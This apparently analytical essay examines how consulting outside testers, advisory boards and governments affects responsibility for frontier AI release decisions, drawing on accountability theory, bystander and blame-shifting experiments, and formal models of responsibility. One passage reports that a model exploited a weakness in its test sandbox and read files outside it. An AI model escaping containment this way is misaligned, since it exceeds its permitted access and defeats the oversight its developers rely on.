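# Outside Consultation and Responsibility for Frontier AI Release Decisions

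## Release decisions, consultation and the meanings of responsibility

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a handful of companies build them. Before releasing a new model, these companies usually ask some outsiders to test it or give advice. Outsiders find faults that staff miss, but consulting them may also affect who has to answer for the release if the model does harm. It may make it clearer who is responsible, or it may involve so many people in the release that nobody is held responsible.

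A release decision is the choice of whether to make a model available outside the company and, if so, when, to whom and with which safeguards. Consultation means asking people outside the chain of command for tests, advice or comments before that decision. Access and safeguards can matter as much as whether the model is released at all. In September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public, with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and went only to people and organisations that Anthropic had vetted. An outside tester could reasonably have supported one release and opposed the other.

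### From internal tests to launch

Before a typical release, company staff test versions of the model from different points in its training, often including one with no safeguards, to measure what it can do and how it behaves. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, a set of published rules that link measured risks to required safeguards and approvals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sorts risks into tiers. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons covers a model that could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat.

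Outside testers often join while this work is still under way. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it gave external evaluators several iterations of the model and says their input contributes to its launch decisions. One testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic itself judged how serious the incident was, and rated it low in severity.

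The results then go to people who advise on whether the risks are acceptable. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and outside experts may do so too. Whoever holds the decision right, meaning the recognised authority to approve a release, then decides; companies give that authority to different people. If a model's remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level, OpenAI commits not to deploy it unless added safeguards bring the risk down. It also writes a justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Advice from the Safety Advisory Group and external experts informs this document "as available and appropriate", which seems to allow a release on which no outsider has advised.

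Finally, the company publishes a system card, the document that reports its tests and the model's known risks, and launches the model. Most readers therefore learn about the outside tests from the company, after the decision has been made.

### Four forms of consultation

External red teams and independent evaluators work on the model itself. A company engages a red team to attack the model and find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards, while an independent evaluator uses its own methods to measure capabilities, behaviour or risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most have worked through an external interface. In March 2026, however, the evaluator METR placed a staff member with Anthropic for three weeks, with access like an employee's, in the first trial of what the paper calls embedded assessment.

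An advisory board is a standing panel of outside experts that advises but has no veto (the power to stop or delay a release regardless of what others want). In a short Bloomberg item titled *OpenAI*, Coulton (2025) reported OpenAI's plan for one such board, a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners.

Government bodies also test models before release, a practice called pre-deployment testing. They can bring knowledge that private testers are not allowed to have. OpenAI accepts, for example, that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

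Public comment is the form of consultation open to the most people, but it usually has the least depth. A company invites anyone to respond to a plan or policy, and respondents have normally seen only a description of the model. Friedler, Singh and colleagues recommend public consultation alongside red-teaming and external audits in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, because red-teaming works poorly for contested matters such as fairness.

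### Six senses of responsibility

The question "who is responsible?" has several meanings, and arguments about consultation often shift between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on responsibility separates the question of who was at fault from the question of what a person's duties are, as when we say a parent is responsible for a child. A finer division helps with release decisions. Suppose an executive approves a model and a customer uses it to commit fraud.

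The customer caused the fraud most directly, but the engineers who trained the model also contributed, as perhaps did a tester who missed a weakness. Any number of people can share responsibility in this causal sense. The decision right, by contrast, exists before anything goes wrong, and here the executive alone holds it, even after asking others for advice.

Answerability is the duty to explain and defend the decision to someone who can judge it. The executive may have the right to make the decision and still owe nobody an explanation. Legal liability is a separate matter of who must pay compensation or a penalty under statutes and precedents. The company may have to pay while no individual in it does.

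The last two senses are psychological. One is the blame other people assign for the fraud, which can fall on someone who had no say. The other is how responsible the executive feels. This matters most before the release, when it may affect how carefully the executive reads a worrying report.

### Accountability and the problem of many hands

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gives a strict definition of answerability. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify some conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition applies fairly easily to companies. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The consequences may be a fine, a veto of the decision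 or simply bad publicity. They need not follow, but without the possibility of them Bovens sees only a "non-committal provision of information".

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A company that calls itself accountable because it is open and conscientious is claiming the virtue. Accountability as a mechanism is narrower than ordinary usage and exists only if somebody can call the company to account.

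By this standard, consultation is not accountability, as Bovens explicitly concludes. The European Commission had presented involving more stakeholders as a way to become more accountable. Bovens replies that consultation gathers views before a decision, whereas accountability examines the decision afterwards, and that consultation lacks "the element of justification, judgement and consequences". A typical model test even reverses the direction of explanation that accountability requires, because the testers explain their findings to the company, which does not have to tell them what it did with those findings.

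The line is not always sharp. Bovens allows that a parliamentary committee may make ministers defend their position before they go to Brussels, and an evaluator with the right to demand reasons before a launch would likewise partly qualify as a forum. A forum also does not have to impose penalties itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices expose mismanagement and usually leave enforcement to parliament. An independent evaluator who is free to publish could work the same way, provided someone with power over the company reads the report.

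A forum also needs an actor to question, and in a large organisation that actor can be hard to find. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to a policy that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He rejects the familiar solutions of placing all responsibility on the person at the top or on the organisation as a whole. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that the people we single out may have been unable to prevent the outcome, or may "take responsibility" and suffer nothing for it. If we hold only the organisation responsible, its members are all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

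Thompson's own approach is to hold individuals responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Much of this approach consists of rejecting bad excuses, such as "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". That is often true in an organisation, since one official can replace another. But if it excused the first official, it would also excuse every replacement, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing no other act was sufficient to produce that outcome.

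Ignorance is not an excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. It does not excuse an executive who failed to foresee a particular mistake but should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Advisers may instead argue that someone else made the final decision. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, an unofficial set of student notes on the 1980 paper, this excuse is weaker the more influence the adviser had.

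Thompson concedes that even when individuals' excuses are rejected, their known faults may not account for all the harm from an oil spill or a financial crisis. He proposes naming particular people in advance as overseers, with a duty to watch how the organisation works and to recommend or make changes, so that they can be held responsible if they fail to do so. He admits the irony that this increases the number of people involved, but the overseers are meant to help because each has a precisely defined job, which many consulted outsiders lack.

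### Two rival claims about consultation

One claim, based on Thompson's treatment of ignorance, is that consultation concentrates responsibility on the person who decides. An executive with a written warning on file cannot say that the danger was not apparent, as one who asked nobody might, and has to explain why the warning did not prevail. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) take a compatible position in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, arguing that developers remain primarily responsible for safety and that the results of outside scrutiny should inform whether and how they deploy a model. Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer make a named senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the assessors' findings and overseeing the response. They also report that companies worry that assessors will uncover improprieties and so create legal or reputational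 risk. That worry makes sense only if a finding can leave a company worse off than it would be without one.

The opposing claim is that consultation dilutes responsibility, because everyone involved can blame someone else. The executive can point to the experts who tested the model, and the experts can reply that they only tested what the company gave them, for as long as it allowed, and decided nothing. Several writers on AI describe similar dilution. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), when multiple roles or teams share responsibility, accountability can weaken until no single actor is answerable. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) gives the example of a company that builds a product on another company's model. After a harm, the product's maker can blame changes in the model, and the model's maker can blame the way the product uses it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes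 a related problem with knowledge, which is so scattered among the makers and operators of AI agents that none has a complete view of the risks.

These accounts are weaker evidence about consultation than they seem, because they concern people who each control part of the work, while a consulted tester usually controls none of it. The more immediate danger is that outsiders lend their names to a decision they did not shape. Anderljung and colleagues warn that badly designed scrutiny can create a false sense of security, and they cite Enron's auditors, who failed to uncover the company's fraud before it collapsed. Friedler and colleagues similarly argue that red-teaming fails when people treat it as a seal of approval, since it can assess a system only on the tests run on it.

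The strength of the concentration argument depends largely on what the advisers said. If five competent groups examine a model carefully and find nothing wrong, an executive who relied on them has a better excuse than one who asked nobody, and that excuse may be sufficient.

Where there was a warning, both claims can still be true, because they conflict only if they concern the same person and the same sense of responsibility. The warning rules out a plea of ignorance and may add to legal exposure, but it does not change who has the right to decide. The executive may feel less responsible for a choice that others seemed to share (diffusion of responsibility), and outsiders may direct some of their anger at the testers (blame shifting). Experiments on shared decisions can measure the size of these psychological effects, but not determine who ought to answer for the release.

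### Four checks and an invented case

To distinguish the meanings of responsibility in a given arrangement, it helps to ask who can stop the release, who must give reasons, who bears the consequences, and who can see the advice.

In a hypothetical case, a chief executive has the right to decide whether to release a new model. Five outside groups have tested it, and four found nothing to justify a delay. The fifth got past the model's safeguards against hacking in two days and asked the company in writing to wait a month. The chief executive releases the model on schedule. Six weeks later, criminals use the same weakness to shut down a hospital's computers.

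Only the chief executive could have stopped this release. The five groups had no veto, even together, and four more objections would have changed the advice but not anyone's powers. The company, however, could have stopped the tests. As Anderljung and colleagues observe, whoever controls access to a model can in practice block scrutiny of it.

The story leaves out the rules that determine whether anyone must give reasons. If the company's safety framework requires the chief executive only to consider outside advice, she may have weighed the objection for a week or never opened it, and nobody outside could tell which. If she had to answer the objection in writing to a board that could dismiss her, she would be an actor and the board a forum in Bovens's sense. The same question applies to the four groups that raised no alarm, which may never have to explain why they missed a weakness that a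 rival found in two days.

The hospital and its patients bear the first consequences, although they had no part in the decision. The company may have to pay compensation, and its chief executive may lose her job. The four groups may lose some reputation, and the company may not invite back the fifth, which was right.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies usually give outsiders access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Suppose the fifth group's contract keeps its report confidential. The developer can then truthfully state in the system card that five outside groups tested the model before release, and many readers will take this to mean that all five approved it. The chief executive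 knew about the weakness whether or not the report is public, so her responsibility is the same by Thompson's criteria. But she would be far more exposed if the report were public, because the hospital could not otherwise find out that she knew.

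## What experiments show about shared decisions and blame

Psychologists and economists have studied diffusion of responsibility and blame shifting, though usually with students rather than executives and with small sums of money at stake. The earliest experiments were about emergencies.

### Bystanders in emergencies

In 1964 *The New York Times* reported that at least 38 people had witnessed Kitty Genovese's murder in New York and that none had called the police. Later research has questioned this account, but the report led Darley and Latané to ask, in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), whether the number of witnesses could itself explain such inaction. An onlooker who knows that others are watching can leave the duty to them, expect to share any blame for doing nothing, or assume that someone has already called for help.

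In one experiment, 72 students joined what they were told was a discussion of personal problems over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a room and heard recorded voices that seemed to be other participants. Partway through, one speaker seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. Among students who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the voice cut out. The figure was 62% among those who thought there was one other listener and 31% among those who thought there were four. The samples were small, with only 13 students each in the conditions with no other listeners and with four.

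The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Students who thought others were listening said this had not affected what they did, but the results suggest otherwise. Advisers may be equally poor judges of whether the presence of other advisers has made them less vigilant.

The victim needs only one person to act. If each of n listeners acts independently with probability p, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the formula that Darley and Latané used. With their percentages, this chance is about 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. By the end of the seizure, the extra listeners had almost exactly made up for each one's greater reluctance, but the victim would have waited longer for help. Within 45 seconds, a single listener would have responded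 about half the time, and a group of five not at all.

By the same arithmetic, consulting several testers is better than consulting one, as long as they work independently. If five groups use similar methods, they may all miss the same weakness, in which case the fifth adds little to what the first found.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that people help less when others are present. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 results from the 1960s to 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The reduction was smaller when the situation seemed dangerous or the bystanders were not strangers to each other. They suggest that danger weakens the effect because people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and more clearly. A tester who watches a model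 break out of its sandbox has fairly clear evidence of a problem, but one who has only an odd test result, which may mean nothing, seems more likely to wait and see whether anyone else is worried.

Evidence from real emergencies is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander was associated with 10% higher odds that someone would intervene. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened.

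This does not contradict the laboratory results, since about three quarters of the bystanders did nothing. Philpot and colleagues did not compare people in groups with people on their own, so they could not tell whether being in a group made each bystander less likely to act. They also counted even mild gestures, such as an open-handed appeal for calm, as help. But the footage suggests that victims in a crowd usually get some help, even if most individuals hold back.

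Testers differ from bystanders in two ways. First, a company pays them to look for problems, so they cannot easily assume that this is someone else's job, unless the company has divided the work so vaguely that two groups each expect the other to check for the same fault. Second, a bystander who pulls two people apart may end the fight, but a tester without a veto can only warn. The fifth group in the hospital case acted as a good bystander would, and the release went ahead anyway.

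### Being pivotal in a group

A person is pivotal if a different choice on her part would have changed the outcome. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied how people behave when they doubt that they are. In a concert hall in Bonn, 124 people, mostly students, each chose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy mouse. Of these, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Everyone who took the money received €10, but if even one member of a group took it, all eight mice died. This time 58.6% took the money, and no group saved its mice. (A laboratory had bred the mice and had no use for them. It would have killed them all without the experiment, as participants learned afterwards.)

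The difference of 12.6 percentage points is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but a second experiment found a larger difference. Students could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one person keeping the money was enough to cancel the whole group's €120 donation, 58.3% kept it. When the researchers unexpectedly repeated the choice, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 points in the groups and hardly changed among people deciding alone.

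The less likely people in the mouse experiment thought they were to be pivotal, the more often they took the money. Someone who cares only about consequences might reason that if there is a 10% chance that everyone else will refuse, giving up €10 is worthwhile only if the mice's lives are worth more than €100. People may have reported low estimates to excuse themselves, but 87 uninvolved observers of the charity experiment gave estimates similar to the participants'.

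People can reason this way without feeling less responsible, so the results are not direct evidence that feelings of responsibility fell. Not everyone reasoned this way, since 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice would not decide the outcome still refused to have the mice killed.

The excuse, which Thompson rejects, is that someone else would have done it anyway. Falk and colleagues quote a version of it from Andrew Fastow, Enron's former chief financial officer, who went to prison for his part in hiding the company's losses. He said that if he had refused, Enron would have found another chief financial officer, but that this did not excuse him. The experiments suggest that many people act on the excuse, but they don't settle whether it is a good one.

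In another version of the charity experiment, 240 students chose one after another and could see what earlier members of their group had done. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed kept the money. In the first round, 43.3% of those who chose first kept the money, much like people deciding alone. But most of them then saw their group lose the donation, and in the second round 76.7% of those who chose first kept the money.

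Advisers could become discouraged in a similar way. A group that has objected to two releases and seen both go ahead may put less effort into its third report, or leave out a doubtful finding that would take weeks to defend. It would not gain €10 by giving up, as the students did, but it might save time and stay on good terms with the company.

The executive can stop the release by herself, so she is like someone deciding alone about a mouse. She may still believe that a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous model, which would make refusing seem pointless. That belief could make her less willing to refuse even if she had consulted nobody.

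### Choosing to share a decision

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided who would be in a group, but companies choose whether to consult outsiders, and their motives may include protecting themselves. El Zein and Bahrami (2020), in *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, give the example of a doctor who records that her colleagues confirmed a diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, the record helps protect her against a malpractice claim and her own regret. They also point out that intelligence analysts who believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003 still cite the agreement among agencies as their best excuse.

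An online gambling experiment, run first with 125 participants and then with 496, tested whether bad outcomes drive people towards groups. In each of 48 rounds, participants decided whether to play alone or to cast one of five votes in a majority decision. After making that decision, they saw two lotteries for the first time and chose between them. They then saw the results of both, so they knew what they had missed.

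People who had just done badly on their own were more likely to join a group for the next round. This fits the idea that groups offer protection, but people who had done badly in a group were also more likely to switch to playing alone, so some of the effect may be a general tendency to try something else after a loss. Better evidence is that the worse people did alone, the more likely they were to join a group, although this was clear only when El Zein and Bahrami combined the two experiments. About half of the participants almost always played the same way, whatever happened.

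Participants' votes in a group also depended less on the expected winnings and on how much they stood to regret than the choices they made alone. If executives behave similarly, sharing a decision might make them less attentive to the risks before a release, as well as less troubled afterwards. But the participants were gambling for a small bonus of their own, and nobody else stood to lose.

A brain-imaging experiment also found signs that people feel less in control of shared decisions. El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022) recorded magnetic activity in participants' brains for *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, participants who shared responsibility showed a weaker intention to move before they learned the outcome. This measure is far removed from how carefully someone reads a safety report.

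Majority voting gives each member a share of the right to decide, but a company that asks for advice keeps that right to itself. Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer (1997) argued in *Taking Advice* that people also use advice partly to share responsibility, especially for important judgements with a high risk of error. This motive is hard to isolate because good advice is also most useful for those judgements. How a company treats its testers may offer a clue, since a company that wanted only protection from blame would have little reason to give them enough time and access to find a serious fault.

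### How blame moves to agents

Other people decide whom to blame, whatever the executive feels. In the main experiment on this, reported in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), students in Zurich divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs, in groups of four. Player A could choose an equal split of five points each, or an unequal split of nine points each for A and B and one point each for the other two players. A could also hand the choice to B, who could not refuse it. One of the two disadvantaged players could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others. The researchers used these deductions to measure blame.

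When A handed over the choice and B chose the unequal split, the disadvantaged players punished mainly B and punished A very little. The As seem to have anticipated this, because they delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it was not. Delegation was also profitable, because about 40% of the Bs chose the unequal split, which gave A nine points with little risk of losing them.

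Bartling and Fischbacher varied the game to see how far the effect went. When A could delegate only to the roll of a die, some blame still moved away from A, but less than when B made the choice. In another version, A could either choose the equal split or delegate, so A could reach an unequal split only by delegating. This should have made A's motive easier to suspect, yet A escaped almost as much of the punishment as before. The disadvantaged players did not learn to punish delegating As more heavily over ten rounds, and the As delegated increasingly often.

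Blaming B is fairly reasonable in this game, because B could have chosen the equal split but took nine points instead. *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) removed that option. Its intermediaries could choose only between two unfair outcomes, but participants still punished them more than when the dictator (the player in A's position) chose directly. Dictators who went through an intermediary received less punishment and kept more money. This experiment is closer to consultation, because a tester without a veto also cannot prevent a harmful release, although the intermediary still made the final choice and a tester does not.

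Blame can also decrease without shifting to anyone else. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which a dictator could either keep $10 instead of sharing it with a recipient, or take the money from an intermediary who would otherwise have shared it. An observer could punish only the dictator. Even when the dictator took the full $10 and left the intermediary with nothing to share, the observer punished him less than for keeping the money directly. The intermediary's presence alone seems to have made the dictator's part look less serious.

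Delegating a decision to an agent may also make selfish outcomes more common. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) found that delegation in dictator games led to less fair divisions. In Bartling and Fischbacher's account of that experiment, the dictator feels less responsible and the agent feels he is only carrying out orders. If they are right, divisions can become less fair even when neither person acts cynically.

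*Receiving Credit* (Argenton, Potters and Yang, 2022) repeated the game online with American students in 2020, some fourteen years after the first sessions in Zurich, and found the same basic punishment pattern, which is good evidence that the original result was not a fluke. Its main purpose was to test whether people assign credit in the same way as blame. In a version with rewards instead of punishments, players gave more to an A who chose the equal split herself than to one who left the choice to B.

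An executive who cares about her reputation might therefore announce a cautious delay as her own decision and present a risky launch as the work of many experts. Outside testers are then likely to feature more prominently in announcements of launches than in announcements of delays, even if they influenced both decisions equally.

Legal scholars have questioned what these games measure. Hill (2015) objects in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* that they capture blameworthy behaviour only indirectly, through reactions to unequal divisions of money. Someone who sees nothing very wrong with keeping most of a windfall may still punish because they are annoyed at receiving one point instead of five. Blame for an attack on a hospital would involve injury, negligence and perhaps a broken promise, and people might be much less lenient towards the person in charge.

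It is less certain whether blame also shifts to people who only give advice. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that it does, since consultants' advice often leads directly to unpopular decisions, and they think this may be an important reason for hiring consultants. They consider this a plausible extension of their results but did not test it. Their most striking example is of temporary executives, who, unlike advisers, make decisions. One firm advertised that an interim manager could take unpopular measures and then leave, so that the permanent leadership would be "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

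### Expecting to justify the decision

An executive who asks for advice may also expect to have to justify what she does with it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on the effects of expecting to justify oneself in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that this expectation improves thinking only under certain conditions. People are most careful and self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they reached the decision than how it turned out.

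Under other conditions, people mostly protect themselves. When they know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards its position. When they make a decision before learning that they will have to explain it, they look for arguments to justify it. People who expect to be judged on results alone may also persist with a failing plan, because abandoning it would mean admitting a mistake.

Timing is therefore a weakness of the usual release process. If the system card is the first place the executive has to explain why she overrode a warning, she will probably write a defence of the launch. She would have more reason to reconsider if she had to answer the warning in writing a week earlier, without knowing what her readers wanted to hear. Even then, a board that had been pressing for an early launch would be a poor audience, because she could satisfy it by agreeing with it.

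Testers also have an audience, since they report to a company that probably wants to launch and can decide whether to hire them again. By the logic of Lerner and Tetlock's review, this should push their conclusions towards the company's view, particularly where the evidence is ambiguous. A company could reduce the pressure by agreeing on the tests and the form of the report in advance, and by judging the testers on how thoroughly they worked.

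Having to justify a decision can also make people avoid making it. Tetlock and Boettger (1994) studied choices about a drug that could have fatal side effects, and found that accountable people were more likely to put the decision off or leave it to someone else. Putting off the release of a dangerous model may be right, but leaving the decision to someone else is a problem if the executive is accountable so that one person has to decide.

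### From student games to release decisions

Paid experts and executives have more at stake than students in a laboratory, but the higher stakes create conflicting incentives. An evaluator's reputation depends on finding faults that others miss, which should counteract the temptation to leave the work to them. But the evaluator may also depend on the company for access and income. An executive could lose her job over a bad release, which gives her a reason to take more care, but also a stronger reason than any student had to arrange for someone else to share the blame.

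Specialist knowledge offers only partial protection. In one variation of the seizure experiment, Darley and Latané told students that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward. This made no detectable difference to how quickly they went for help, but only five students took part. Smaller testers might be more inclined to defer when working with a famous laboratory, and five cases are too few to rule that out.

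The public also knows much less than the players in the delegation games did. The disadvantaged players in Zurich knew who had made the choice and what the alternatives were. People who mistake outside testing for approval may blame testers who opposed the release, at least until the testers' warning becomes public.

A small change would make the Zurich game much more like consultation. Player B would recommend one of the two splits, A would hear the recommendation and then choose, and the disadvantaged players could punish either of them. Neither Bartling and Fischbacher nor Argenton and colleagues ran this version. If players punished A less for an unequal split when B had recommended it, advice alone would be enough to shift blame. The case in which B recommended the equal split and A ignored it would be more revealing. The disadvantaged players would learn what B had recommended in half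 of the groups, and only that A had asked for a recommendation in the other half.

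## Calculating each party's share of responsibility

In the Zurich games, the disadvantaged players decided how much blame each person deserved. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have instead tried to calculate each person's part in an outcome, using the rules of the decision and what everyone did. Their methods give exact answers, but the answers depend on assumptions that often fit AI releases badly.

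### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Under the simplest test of causation, an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails for lopsided votes. If five reviewers vote unanimously to release a model and only three votes are needed, no single vote made a difference, so nobody seems to have caused the release. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, address this by counting how many other things would have to change before one person's choice became pivotal. If the smallest number of changes is k, that person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Someone whose choice was not a cause at all has a degree of 0.

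In the 5–0 vote, two other reviewers would have to switch sides before any one reviewer's vote decided the outcome, so each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1/3. The same method gives very different results under other voting rules.

| How the company approved the release | Executive | Each approving reviewer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive decided alone and would have ignored all five reviewers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
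| The executive and five reviewers each had a veto, and all approved | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Five reviewers decided by majority, 5–0 | no vote | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Five reviewers decided by majority, 4–1 | no vote | 1/2 | 2 |
| Five reviewers decided by majority, 3–2 | no vote | 1 | 3 |

The degrees do not have to add up to any fixed total. An executive who gives someone else a veto therefore keeps a degree of 1 if both approve, because either of them could have stopped the release. Her degree falls only if another person's approval could have replaced hers. If either of two executives could approve a release alone and both did, each has a degree of 1/2. An executive who wanted a smaller share would do best to become one voter among many and aim for a unanimous result. (Compensation works differently. The hospital's losses are a fixed sum, so whatever one party pays, the others need not.)

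The advisers' degree of zero assumes that the executive would have ignored them. Suppose instead that in the hospital case she would have delayed the release if three of the five groups had objected, but only one did. Each of the other four would have become pivotal if one more group had objected, so each has a degree of 1/2, while the executive still has 1 and the group that objected has 0. Advisers can therefore have some responsibility through their influence alone, without reducing hers. But outsiders can rarely calculate the advisers' responsibility, because they don't know how many objections would have changed her mind. They could if the company published a rule beforehand, such as delaying a release whenever two groups object.

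Chockler and Halpern also discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, and Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we may imagine a case in which Billy throws and misses. An executive whose competitor was about to release an equally dangerous model is in Suzy's position. If Suzy's degree is 1/2, the competitor's plans halve the executive's responsibility, and nine such competitors would reduce it to a tenth. Thompson would not accept even the smaller reduction, which seems a good reason not to read the numbers as moral judgments. Chockler and Halpern don't present them that way, since their definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had.

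They account for knowledge separately, through the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given what she believed before acting. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner without knowing which one of their rifles holds live bullets, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

An executive's degree of blame therefore depends on what her advisers tell her. Suppose she believes there is a 4% chance that criminals will use a new model to attack a hospital, which they could not do without it. If she releases it without consulting anyone, her degree of blame is 0.04. Suppose instead that she consults testers who have a 10% chance of finding something alarming. A warning would raise her estimate of the risk to 31%, and a clean report would lower it to 1%. If she releases the model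 either way, her blame will be 0.31 or 0.01, and the average, weighted by the probability of each report, is still 0.04. Consultation lowers her expected blame only if she is prepared to act on it. If she cancels the release when warned, the average falls to 0.009.

If she didn't open the report, her estimate would stay low. But Chockler and Halpern note that a court may judge people by what they should have known, and Thompson would too.

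### Finding the flaw

Reviewers can warn about a flaw only if at least one of them finds it. The formula for bystanders, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance of this happening with n independent reviewers, where p is each reviewer's chance of finding the flaw. If each has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one of five finds it is 83%.

When any one of five testers can stop a release, having the other four does not reduce a tester's responsibility for failure. If all five miss a flaw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have prevented the release. By contrast, each has a degree of only 1/5 for catching a flaw that all five find, because the check would have worked even if four of them had missed it.

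Testers may become less careful when they know that others are checking too. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, partly because of this kind of shirking. He also warned that each new guard might be working for the attackers, and that managers who feel safer may take more risks.

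Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone and loses 15 percentage points for every colleague added. By the detection formula, protection then peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) showed that this result depends heavily on how shirking is modeled. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, protection peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, the peak is nearly 100%. Bunn noted that there was no public data on how strong the effect was, and proposed measuring it in mock attacks. AI companies could similarly plant known flaws in a model and compare how many each tester finds when working alone and when told that others are working on it too.

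Five testers would do worse than one only if they shirked severely. If a lone tester finds 30% of flaws, five find fewer only when (1 − p)^5 exceeds 0.7, where p is each tester's detection rate. This requires p to fall below about 0.07, so each tester would have to lose more than three quarters of her effectiveness.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out when adding checkers could make a team miss more errors, if each person chooses how hard to work. Each team member weighs the effort of checking against a punishment that everyone suffers if an error gets through. As the team grows, each member checks less carefully. Whether the team misses more errors depends on how quickly the effort rises as a checker tries to miss fewer. If each halving of a checker's miss rate takes the same extra effort, the added checkers exactly offset the loss of care, and a team of ten lets through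 as many errors as one person. If each halving takes more effort than the last, adding people helps. This seems more likely in AI testing, where the first weaknesses are often easy to find and the last ones very hard, though Cheng's result is purely theoretical.

A more serious problem is that testers are not independent. Suppose none of the five groups' methods can detect 40% of serious flaws, the same 40% for every group, and each group finds half of the rest. Each still finds 30% of all serious flaws, but together they find 58% instead of the 83% they would find if they were independent. Adding more groups that use the same methods could not raise the total above 60%. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, found something similar when he simulated Sagan's guards. An earlier version reported that failures with a common cause made security worse as the force grew, whereas shirking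 by itself only wasted effort.

After a failure, it is hard to tell whether having many reviewers contributed to it or whether they all relied on the same misleading information. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because its makers had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Don Norman suspected that the flaw survived partly because there were so many reviewers. But the reviewers may equally well have all studied the same misleading documents, in which case fewer reviewers would have done no better.

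### Reporting a flaw that everyone knows about

A tester who finds a flaw may leave it to someone else to report. Suppose n reviewers all know of the same flaw, and each knows that the others know. A reviewer who reports it loses c, in time, friction with the company and perhaps future work. If at least one reports it, the company fixes the flaw and every reviewer gains b, which is larger than c. Each reviewer therefore does best to report only if no one else will. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed games of this kind and connected them with the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané described.

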